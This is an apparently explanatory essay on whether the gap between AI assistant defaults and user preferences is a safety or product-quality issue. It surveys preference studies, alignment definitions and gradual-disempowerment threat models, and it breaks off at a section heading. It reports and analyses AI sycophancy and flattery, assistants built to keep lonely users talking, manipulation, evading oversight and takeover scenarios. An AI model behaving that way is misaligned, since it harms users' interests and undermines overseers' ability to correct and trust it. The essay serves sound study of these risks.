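# Is the Mismatch Between an AI Assistant's Defaults and Its Users' Preferences a Safety Problem or a Product-Quality Problem?

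## What the mismatch is and what the two sides claim

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, which its developer has trained further to hold conversations and carry out requests. An assistant's defaults are what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has said otherwise. They include how long and how blunt its answers are, whether it takes sides on political questions, and whether it praises a draft before criticising it. A developer typically ships one set of defaults to all its users, who number in the hundreds of millions for ChatGPT and want different things. The mismatch is the gap between an assistant's default behaviour and what a particular user wants or would benefit from.

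On the product-quality view, the mismatch is an ordinary design fault, and customer choice, competition and normal product improvement will fix it. On the safety view, the mismatch, or the way firms fix it, contributes to serious harm to individuals, to society or, at the extreme, to humanity's control over its own future.

At the end of October 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind free ChatGPT to give shorter answers with less flattery, and the results show why safety and product quality are hard to separate. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the update reached everyone on the free and Go plans, while the main model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. On OpenAI's own set of health questions, answers shrank by about 12% and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Factual error rates rose on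 all six of the company's measures compared with the version of three weeks earlier, though they stayed below those of the August model. The reported figures do not show that the new tone caused the errors. But users received, in one update they had not asked for, both changes in length and flattery, which look like matters of taste, and wrong answers about health, which do not.

### How an assistant gets its defaults

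Much of an assistant's default behaviour comes from training on human ratings. The developer samples several responses to the same prompt, asks people which one they prefer, and adjusts the model towards the responses they chose. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model that predicts which response people will like, then trains the assistant to score well on that prediction. The developer usually combines comparisons from all raters, even those who disagree. Each response gets a single predicted score that doesn't depend on who is asking, so training leaves open which of several behaviours is right for a particular user, a condition called underspecification.

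Variety can also disappear before anyone rates the responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort drawn from their faith and others a secular reply, but if the model never produces the religious reply, no rater can choose it. To see how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each, three of which had been curated to span a known dimension of human values, such as secular versus traditional. People's choices varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models clustered around secular and individualist values and matched only 41%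 of people's preferences. That figure is approximate because an automated judge with an accuracy of 80 to 91% sorted the models' answers.

The models could give traditional responses but usually did not by default. When the researchers asked a model for four responses representing diverse values, the share of response sets containing a traditional one rose from 15% to 60%.

The developer can also write down how it wants its models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and uses to train and evaluate models. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference, and concedes that its released models do not yet fully match the spec.

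The last of these is the system prompt, an instruction that OpenAI or a business building on its models places before the conversation. A shop might use one to limit its chatbot to questions about orders. Users often cannot see these instructions.

The Model Spec ranks all such instructions by authority, and the rank determines what a dissatisfied user can do. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels in the October 2025 version:

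| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, within a conversation | Refusing to help make a bomb |
| System | OpenAI only | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The business deploying the model, or OpenAI | A shop's limits on what its chatbot discusses |
| User | The user or the business, by explicit instruction | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| Guideline | The user or the business, explicitly or through context | Tone, length, avoiding swear words |

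Most of what people complain about is in the two lowest levels. Someone who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Objectivity is harder to override, and a user who wants a slanted account has to ask for it explicitly.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, with clarifications on 18 August 2026 and a larger update on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged. However, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance, on the grounds that the form of an answer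 should follow each user's language, culture and preferences, as shown by the user's feedback and context. This is personalisation, which means adapting an assistant to one user through settings, memory, inferred traits or individual feedback.

OpenAI limits how far the assistant should adapt to a user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat and later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The assistant should still give both sides' arguments unless the user has explicitly requested a partisan reading. OpenAI therefore wants the assistant to adapt its style silently but change its account of the facts only on request. How well its models do this is a separate, empirical question.

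### How far preferences differ

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large attempt to measure the differences, made in late 2023. The researchers surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries on what they wanted from a language model, then had them converse with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a sliding scale, which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The study collected 8,011 conversations.

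Nearly everyone agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving them average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. People disagreed more about whether it was important for a model to reflect their own values. The average score was 54 with a standard deviation of 26, and answers ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement. No model pleased a majority. In the representative American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice against three other models drawn at random, compared with 25% by chance.

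The 45% probably overstates how much tastes differ. Each response was one random draw from a model, so some of the losses were due to chance. The researchers also asked participants to spend two thirds of their conversations on their values or on controversial subjects, where disagreement is most likely, and capped answers at about 50 words. The models are long out of date, but the finding about who does the rating is less likely to become outdated. Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans picked models that did better for the American population on average than those picked by representative panels of the same size, but worse for non-white people, so a default can score well on average while serving a minority worse.

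OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) later compared people's preferences with the company's own specification, the Model Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is open to dispute, ranked four candidate responses and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

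There are reasons to discount the reassuring figure of 80 per cent. The ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, which may have moved its rankings closer to what most people prefer. OpenAI chose the prompts, and every participant could read English. The figure also measures people's agreement with a document, so it is weak evidence of how well the assistant as shipped would suit them. OpenAI acknowledges in the same text that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone.

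A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined the reasons behind the rankings. It published about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had written and rated for 986 prompts. Many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary and another was to include the relevant Islamic context, so no single answer can satisfy both. The researchers conclude that where preferences split like this there may be no stable target for a model, and that a low score is "not by itself evidence of a safety or product issue".

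That caution applies to all of these surveys. They show that people want different things, and that they differ more on values and the limits of acceptable speech than on accuracy. The surveys recorded which of a few side-by-side answers people preferred, but none followed participants to find out whether the less preferred answer left anyone worse off. Kirk and colleagues add that people may prefer things that are against their own interests, because they are short-sighted or lack information, and cite people who want human-like assistants despite evidence of harm.

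### Three users and one setting

A small calculation shows what has to be added to a difference in preferences before it becomes a safety matter. Suppose an assistant has a single setting for bluntness, from 0 to 10, and three users who want 2, 5 and 8. Let the cost of a misfit be the square of the distance between the setting *d* and what the user wants. The developer then minimises

(*d* − 2)² + (*d* − 5)² + (*d* − 8)²

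and the answer is the mean, *d* = 5. The first user bears a loss of 9, the second 0 and the third 9. Two people find the assistant slightly off, in opposite directions and to the same degree. This looks like taste, and a slider in the settings menu would deal with it.

Now suppose that a misfit harms the third user ten times as much. Perhaps this person is about to put their savings into a bad business plan, and only plain speech will talk them out of it. The best default becomes the weighted mean, (2 + 5 + 10 × 8) / 12 = 7.25.

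| Default | Loss, user wanting 2 | Loss, user wanting 5 | Loss, user wanting 8 (tenfold cost) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 90 | 99 |
| 7.25 | 27.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 38.3 |

The preferences are the same as before, but the changed stakes justify a default that annoys two users to protect one. Engineers reason about safety margins the same way. A developer who knew the preferences but not the harms would keep the default at 5 and never learn that most of the harm falls on one person. A preference survey alone cannot establish user-specific safety, meaning whether a response is safe for a particular person given their circumstances.

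Personalisation reduces every loss in the table to zero if people ask for what is good for them. But if the third user asks for a 2 and would benefit from an 8, an assistant that complies is six points away from what this person needs. The loss is then 10 × 36 = 360, four times the loss from leaving the default at 5.

### Three meanings of "safety problem"

The third user's ruin would be a serious harm to an individual. A trial or a well-documented case could establish it without any theory about society. Medicines and cars raise safety problems in this sense.

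Structural risk is harm that comes from the combined effects of many people and institutions using AI, rather than from any single failure. If millions of people made slightly worse decisions because their assistants agreed with them too readily, or if public debate narrowed because every assistant leaned the same way, each conversation might look acceptable on its own. Evidence of such harm has to come from whole populations over time, and it is much scarcer.

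Catastrophic risk means very large or irreversible harm, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control. Few people would expect an assistant's ill-fitting tone to cause such harm directly. Some authors propose that it could do so indirectly through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation.

Proving harm in one sense does not prove it in the next. A documented tragedy does not settle whether there is also structural harm, and structural harm could be real and widespread but still reversible.

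### The two chains of claims

Few authors have explicitly asked whether the mismatch is a safety problem or a quality problem, so both positions here are reconstructions from what people have argued about related subjects. Each position rests on a series of dependent claims, and evidence against any one of them could defeat it.

The safety view's first claim is that the mismatch, or the attempt to fix it, causes harm. A default can be wrong for a user for whom a poor fit has serious consequences. Tailoring can lead to sycophancy, where the assistant sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests to agree with or flatter them. It can also become manipulation, which bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it, or encourage overreliance, where users depend on the assistant more than its reliability or their own interests justify. *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*,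 from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-policy think tank, associates human-like personalities with emotional dependency and delusional behaviour, and personalisation with intimate inferences and addictive experiences. It presents these as risks for designers to manage and doesn't estimate how often they occur. Randomised trials in which users of a flattering or tailored assistant ended up no worse off than a control group would be strong evidence against this first claim.

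The harm must then accumulate, across people or over time. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support, because misfits are unlikely to cancel out when 21 models lean in the same direction, though a lean is not in itself a harm. This step would fail if the effects faded within weeks, or if conversation records showed that bad cases stayed rare as use grew. Finally, the problem must go uncorrected, either because users don't notice it or because they like it and firms profit from giving them what they like. A record of developers catching such faults early and reversing them at their own expense would be evidence against this.

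The safety view rests on a chain of claims, and how many of them must be true depends on what "safety" means. If it means preventing harm to individuals, the first claim is enough. If it means preventing structural risk, all the claims must be true. If it means preventing catastrophic risk, the accumulated loss must also be enormous or impossible for people to undo.

The product-quality view relies on customers to correct the mismatch. Users notice when an assistant serves them badly and can adjust it or switch to a rival, so firms that want to keep them respond. OpenAI made a similar argument in the October 2025 Model Spec, where it justified giving businesses wide latitude by saying that those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That remark concerns restrictions, which users notice immediately. Extending it to flattery or bad advice is a shaky inference, because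 a person who has been told a pleasant falsehood may not complain.

Noticing the problem is therefore the step most vulnerable to failure. It fails if people rate the answer that harms them above the one that helps. The next step, in which users act on the problem, fails if hardly anyone changes the settings, or if an assistant's stored memory of a user makes it hard to leave. Firms' response fails if they tune their products to win quick approval, or if the harm falls on someone other than the customer.

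Both chains can also fail together. Suppose users do not notice a harm, so the market does not correct it, but the harm stays confined to a small number of vulnerable people and never builds up. Like a defective brake, the mismatch would then be a danger to particular people, and societies already have testing, recalls and liability law for such dangers. It would have little bearing on humanity's long-term control of AI.

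## Whether the mismatch counts as misalignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Many of them worry about catastrophe, so calling an ill-fitting default "misaligned" associates it with the loss of human control. But they define alignment in several ways, and the mismatch counts as misalignment under only some definitions.

### Trying to help and getting it wrong

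In 2018 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training on human preferences, proposed a narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. He counts this assistant as aligned, and knowing more about the operator would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He treats working out what people want as a mostly separate problem, although an aligned AI would try to help with it, for instance by asking which fruit to buy if the choice mattered enough to justify interrupting the operator.

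By this definition, most of the mismatch does not count as misalignment. An assistant that gives a blunt answer to someone who would have preferred a gentle one is usually in the same position as the apple buyer.

Flattery is harder to classify. A system may flatter a user because training has made it aim at approval, or because it is trying to help and has misjudged what the user wants. The user sees the same words either way. Christiano concedes that his definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system. He also warns against assuming that a system's motive is whatever objective its developers trained it on. Applying his definition to sycophancy therefore requires establishing what the system is aiming at.

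Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, objected that the definition treated urgent problems as matters of mere competence. He had in mind helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. He thought an AI that sincerely tried to help could still corrupt its users' values by causing something like a more powerful version of social media addiction, or by producing wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. Christiano replied that nobody should use a definition to settle research priorities, and that he should not have defended his own definition partly by calling the problems it excluded less urgent.

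### Christiano and Casper on today's products

In 2022 Christiano applied the distinction to commercial products. He now described the technical problem as building systems that try to do what their *designer* wants. The change from "operator" to "designer" matters because the company that designs an assistant and the person using it may want different things. If the company wants bland answers and the user wants frank ones, a bland assistant is aligned only with the company.

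Christiano argued that solving the technical problem of alignment would let developers decide whether their systems produce sexual content or comment on politics. Developers could make different choices, customers could use whichever AI they liked, and regulators could set limits. He had views on those choices but did not consider them part of his work as an alignment researcher. He worked on alignment mainly because of the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at around 10–20%. He still called existing systems misaligned, since they often did things their designers didn't want, and he valued them for testing techniques.

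He worried that if companies used alignment techniques to make extremely conservative and inoffensive assistants, frustrated users might come to think that alignment meant making AI inoffensive, and turn against the whole effort. One reader gave the example of Stability AI, which had removed sexual content from the training data for version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The new version seemed to be worse at drawing people, and the reader knew of someone who had bought a machine with four high-end processors to train a different model. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests how the mismatch could affect safety indirectly, by driving annoyed users towards models that no company monitors.

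Another reader doubted there would be a backlash unless a few large companies supplied all the competitive models, and thought it would then be reasonable to fear concentrated power. Christiano expected few giant training runs, but enough competition to keep developers' profits reasonable. He wrote that people who don't share your values can still build products you like, and that you can choose among them. This is close to the product-quality view, and it comes from someone who takes extinction seriously. But he did not think choice would remove all the resentment, just as someone who finds most house interiors ugly may end up in a house they like and still resent the search.

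In a reply that he said was not an objection, Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged safety researchers to put more emphasis on near-term applications, for three reasons. Harms short of extinction matter in themselves, just as poverty and ill health do. He also found it hard to imagine making near-term AI go well without developing tools and policies that would help when the stakes were higher. Finally, safety researchers needed allies and were losing them by seeming to dismiss people who worked on current harms. Casper thought this neglect caused much more backlash than inoffensive chatbots did.

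In the comments, Christiano agreed with Casper's most important claims and said that some near-term applications might be top priorities. But he wanted to keep the purposes distinct so that people would judge his research by the right standard. He was working on ways to detect when a model reaches its output by an abnormal internal process, and he said a reviewer who thought this work was meant to prevent self-driving-car crashes would find many of his technical choices very strange. Casper was unconvinced, arguing that any misaligned model has some inputs that make it do bad things, so a tool for finding those inputs should be useful for cars too. Another participant pointed out that a lie detector would do little for a car that drives badly because it lacks the ability to drive better.

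Christiano and Casper thus agree that current harms matter and that work on today's systems can help with later ones. They disagree about how many techniques will carry over, and the answer probably varies across different parts of the mismatch. Learning that a user likes bullet points is not relevant to honesty, but research on stopping a model from telling users what they want to hear is. Christiano expected honesty to become harder to secure as people lose the ability to check an AI's claims.

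### When a better fit makes something else worse

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals that researchers pursue under the name "alignment". Task Reliability means that a system does what we want. Social Judiciousness means that a system does not create or worsen undesirable social trends in the settings where people use it. Takeover Avoidance means that a powerful system does not optimise for undesirable effects in the real world. Researchers who pursue this third ideal mostly fear that future systems will escape human control.

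The mismatch fits most easily under Task Reliability. As an example of this sense of "alignment", Jha and colleagues quote the OpenAI researchers who introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Those researchers called language models "not aligned with their users" because the output could be untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful. In this sense, a default that doesn't suit users is misaligned almost by definition, but calling it misaligned doesn't imply that it is dangerous.

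Jha and colleagues' main claim is that an intervention can serve one ideal and damage another. Their example is sycophancy. Reducing it might keep people out of personalised bubbles of false belief, and so lower the chance of gradual disempowerment. But an assistant may need better access to established facts to push back on users, and this could also make it more aware of its own situation and so better able to evade oversight. Alternatively, its developer may train it to refuse certain requests, such as help with a pseudoscientific theory. A researcher worried about disempowerment might also object to that, because it gives AI companies the power to override users' beliefs. That researcher might prefer a non-judgmental assistant, which would leave the false beliefs unchallenged.

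The same conflict arises when a developer tries to fit an assistant to each user. Suppose a man with a homemade theory of physics wants an enthusiastic collaborator. An assistant that adapts to him may strengthen a delusion, while one that resists relies on its developer's judgment of what is true. Either way, tailoring the response well requires information about him that would also help a system trying to manipulate him.

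Jha and colleagues have not measured how often the ideals conflict in practice, and such conflicts may be rare. They accept that some techniques are useful from more than one perspective. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance while doing little harm to the capabilities that matter for Task Reliability. But they leave open how far other interventions, such as those that reduce false statements, also increase abilities relevant to deceiving overseers. Their argument establishes that improving the fit could reduce safety, but not by how much.

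### Whose interests the assistant serves

Christiano's definitions compare an AI with one person or one company at a time. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that alignment involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. It might manipulate users to serve the developer's goals, help a user dominate other people, or restrict users too much for a collective goal such as national security. It can also be misaligned when it harms users or society and nobody gains, for example when people lose skills through long reliance on it.

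On this account, a user's satisfaction does not prove alignment. Gabriel and Keeling expect commercial pressure to produce assistants that people like but that fall well short of what would be good for them. They also list insensitivity to local values and to the needs of particular groups among the risks of misalignment, which covers part of the mismatch. Yet an assistant that favours the user over the developer, for example through privacy protections that deprive the company of valuable data, may be perfectly aligned even if it is unprofitable.

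Three cases show how much the verdict depends on the definition:

| Case | Tries to do what the user wants | Tries to do what the designer wants | Favours no party unduly and does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is blunter than a user likes because it doesn't know their taste | Aligned, but mistaken | Aligned | Aligned, unless the user comes to harm |
| The assistant flatters users although its developer has told it not to | Unclear | Misaligned | Misaligned if users come to harm |
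| The assistant keeps users talking longer than they want to, as its developer intended | Misaligned | Aligned | Misaligned |

The last case is the most awkward for a purely technical definition, because the developer has solved its engineering problem and made users worse off by doing so.

### Tastes, considered interests and unformed goals

"What the user wants" is ambiguous. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things an AI might align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. An assistant can align with some of these but not others.

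Matters of taste, such as length, warmth and swearing, are the easiest case because the user has the final say and can tell at once whether the assistant got them right.

Considered interests are what a person would endorse after reflection or with hindsight. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that training on immediate ratings systematically neglects these interests. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and each time the assistant answers that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is unreasonable, but over several weeks the answers can delay an honest look at the situation. Training favors approval because approval is immediate and plentiful, while the harm appears late and the developer cannot easily trace it to any one reply.

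Anderson and colleagues therefore want each provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that it optimises for long-term well-being. Users would also pick a role for the assistant. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them when it matters. At present, they argue, the assistant acts as a compliant concierge even for people who are implicitly asking for something else. They call this mismatch "partly a product-design failure", and letting users choose a role would be a change to the product's design.

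But they deny that product design is enough. They argue that if developers keep training a model for short-term approval, an interface built around the model will constantly work against that training, and later updates may weaken the interface's effect. They want developers to train for outcomes such as less regret, using follow-ups days or weeks later. Their case against relying on product design is a prediction about incentives, and Anderson and colleagues don't test whether a coach mode would become less effective over time or whether its users would do better. An optional mode also leaves the default unchanged, and the people whom flattery harms most may be the least likely to ask for a coach.

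*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from several universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, goes further. It compares the alignment field to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness before researchers began to study what makes a life go well. The paper calls preventing harm "negative alignment" and proposes adding "positive alignment", in which AI actively supports human flourishing while remaining safe. An assistant can obey every safety rule and still flatter people when they need the truth, or give them quick answers when they need understanding.

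This distinction allows a third answer besides safety and quality. On the broad definition, an assistant that leaves its users no wiser may be misaligned without being unsafe. Laukkonen and colleagues do not fully separate alignment from safety, however. They suggest, but do not claim to have found, that a model with positive aims might entirely avoid harms such as sycophancy, which safety teams now address one at a time. They also accept that a developer who cannot get an AI to follow intentions is unlikely to get it to support flourishing.

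Both proposals can be criticised as paternalistic, since someone has to decide what is good for the user. Both groups answer that users should choose. Laukkonen and colleagues would let one person have an assistant that simply follows instructions and another authorise one that holds them to their long-term goals. Anderson and colleagues admit that this doesn't remove the problem, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people's choices.

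Sometimes the user has no settled goal for the assistant to match. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) is about people who give an instruction before they have worked out what they want. For example, someone might ask for an essay without having decided what to argue. An assistant that writes the whole essay makes that decision for them.

Jo and colleagues describe three ways in which this goes wrong. The assistant may carry out the task before the user has formed an intention, which they call premature execution. Its early suggestions may anchor the user's later thinking. Or the user may feel satisfied at first and regret the result, which they propose to measure as

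max(*s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₊Δ, 0)

where *s*ₜ is the user's satisfaction when the conversation ends and *s*ₜ₊Δ is their satisfaction some time later. A student who rates a finished problem set 8 out of 10 tonight and 3 after the exam scores 5 on this measure. Companies rarely have the later rating.

Personalisation helps less here than it does with tastes. People are most likely to have unformed goals when a task is new to them, which is also when the assistant has little or no history to learn from. Their needs also change from task to task. When someone asks for the solution to a maths problem, the assistant may be unable to tell whether they are a student who needs to learn the method or an engineer who just needs the answer.

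The assistant could ask, but questions try people's patience. Jo and colleagues propose that it minimise

E[*M*] + λ*C*

where E[*M*] is the expected cost of misjudging the user, *C* is the cost of gathering more information, and λ is the weight the developer gives to that second cost. Suppose a wrong guess costs 5. The assistant guesses wrongly 30% of the time without asking, and 10% of the time after one question with *C* = 1. Answering immediately costs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, while asking costs 0.1 × 5 + λ = 0.5 + λ. The assistant should ask only if λ is below 1, so a developer that prizes speed will ship one that guesses. Now suppose the assistant acts on the user's behalf, and a wrong guess sends an email that the user cannot take back, at a cost of 50. Asking is then worthwhile for any λ below 10. The user's uncertainty is the same in both cases, but a developer who keeps the setting that suited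 essays may cause lasting harm once the assistant can act.

The evidence that current methods fail in this way is limited. Jo and colleagues tried two systems on scenarios in writing, education and advice. CollabLLM, trained to collaborate over a whole conversation, often produced polished output before the user had made the key decisions. STaR-GATE, trained to ask clarifying questions, tended to ask generic ones. These examples don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. Jo and colleagues also acknowledge that people prefer quick, low-effort help and may not welcome an assistant that slows them down.

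### What depends on the label

A dispute is merely verbal if it disappears when both sides replace the contested word with a description. Part of the dispute over "misalignment" is verbal in this sense. Christiano could call an irritating tone a product decision and someone else could call it misalignment, yet both could expect the same consequences. Other parts are disagreements about facts, such as how likely an AI takeover is. Jha and colleagues note that almost nobody wants a takeover, so researchers who put other work first must think it implausible.

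Research priorities should depend on such facts more than on the label. One participant in the discussion of Casper's reply suggested that near-term problems most deserve safety researchers' attention when a product is very widely used and its maker has little incentive to fix the fault. He had recommender systems in mind, but the test also applies to assistants. By that test, overlong answers are a low priority, because users complain about them and companies want to please users. Flattery is a higher priority if users reward it, since companies then have little incentive to remove it. In practice the label still influences who works on what, as Wei Dai feared, because people who hear that alignment is urgent will assume that anything called alignment is urgent too.

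The label affects release decisions when a company lets only safety findings delay a product. Asked how he would judge whether GPT-4 might kill everyone, Christiano said he would test whether it could take over if it tried, and then consider whether its training might lead it to try. If both seemed plausible, the developer would have to show why it was confident that this would not happen. This test doesn't measure how well the model suits its users. Anderson and colleagues want providers to repeat the same well-being evaluations after every major update and check whether the model has become more flattering. A company could do both, calling the first safety and the second quality control. But if the quality-control team can't stop a launch, a harmful update will go out, and the company can only withdraw it afterwards, as OpenAI did with a flattering one.

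The choice of words may matter most for accountability. *Misaligned* describes a model, and a company can present a misaligned model as a technical accident. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that the developer chose, maintains and may revise every feature the user deals with. Making the assistant serve the user at a given moment is therefore different from making the developer's choices fulfil its duties to the user. One reader of Christiano's 2022 argument wanted OpenAI to state prominently that it had aligned ChatGPT to raters it had selected, so that angry users would blame the company rather than the idea of steering a model.

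The European Union's AI Act also refers to alignment with human intent, but as Jha and colleagues point out, its discussion of auditing does not distinguish between kinds of alignment. So one auditor might look for demographic bias and another for the ability to self-replicate. An auditor who checked only whether a model did what its developer intended would pass an assistant that the developer had built to keep lonely people talking.

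## The argument that small mismatches add up to loss of human influence

An assistant that keeps lonely people talking harms individual users. Showing how such harms could lead to a loss of human influence over society takes several more steps, and no single work sets out all of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how people could lose that influence, but its argument doesn't start from how well an assistant suits its user. Other writers connect that loss to everyday conversations.

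### Why institutions respond to people

Kulveit and colleagues describe an AI catastrophe that is slower than the sudden takeover in most such stories and does not require any AI system to seek power. People steer the economy, culture and the state partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because all three need their work to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

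In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI does the work instead, wages shrink and production follows human wishes less closely.

Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs and practices need people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their communities. That limit weakens once AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them.

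Competition makes the process hard to stop. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure. Fixing one system can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people rely for their income on a state that no longer needs them. The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, or absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure food and energy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become irreversible and might end in human extinction.

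Their economic figures describe the present, and their historical comparisons suggest that a government's need for its citizens can restrain it. But no modern economy has ever run without human labour, so the claim that institutions would stop responding to people is an inference from incentives.

Critics have challenged different parts of the inference. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But the process might interrupt itself, since consumers without wages buy less and angry voters can restrict AI while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues can answer the point about spending, since they imagine AI systems controlling a growing share of resources and keeping the economy growing. They also expect companies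 to use their new wealth to influence voters and governments, but their argument doesn't settle whether this would happen before a backlash.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that AI must gain power as it becomes more capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, just as factory work changed from manual labour to supervising machines. They think market forces will drive this change, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

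The two sides are closer than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person has to approve every action, either that person becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They trust cheaper methods, such as auditing, monitoring and systems that stop automatically when something goes wrong. The two sides disagree about whether such control keeps people influential. A company that once needed three hundred employees could control its AI very well with three. Its owners would be safe from accidents, but most of the people whose work once gave them leverage would have lost it.

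### From one conversation to the economy

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) connects this scenario to ordinary conversations. It defines situational disempowerment as what happens when a person's beliefs about reality become inaccurate, their value judgments stop reflecting their own values, or their actions depart from those values. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the paper extends the original argument and is not an independent check on it.

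The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. Or the person might understand the facts and want to protect the forest but be too busy to write to the authorities, so the assistant drafts a comment that doesn't express their view. This last case can happen without any deception.

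Sharma and colleagues contend that people will compete with teams of a person and an AI assistant before they compete with fully autonomous AI. Suppose the output of these teams departs systematically from the values that people working alone would have expressed. If the teams are faster or more capable, they will still outcompete people working alone, and more and more economically and culturally important work will depart from human values in the same way.

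Sharma and colleagues measured how often conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, could distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions, and found that severe cases were rare. They did not measure whether people working with an assistant outcompete people working alone, or whether the assisted work expresses different values. A direct test could compare public comments that people wrote with and without an assistant, then ask the writers weeks later which comments matched what they had meant. Some would probably prefer the assisted version. An assistant can help people with poor English or little free time express views that officials would otherwise never hear, and the net effect on human influence could be positive.

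Under this definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation, which doesn't count. Their claim is therefore narrower than a general worry about dependence.

Competition could amplify the effect. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) suggests that people who rely more on AI advice may be more successful, so a flaw in the advice would be concentrated among the powerful. The note's author wrote ideal answers to several high-stakes questions and compared them with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. In one question, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team has found worrying anomalies. The assistants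 mostly analysed the strategic situation in detail, and rarely asked whether there were options besides pausing or continuing, or whether one person should be making the decision.

In this case, one ill-suited answer could matter a great deal, even without millions of small errors. The case is also weak evidence, because the author spent a couple of days on the work, judged the answers against personal hopes for them, and calls the conclusions very tentative.

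### Whether small distortions compound

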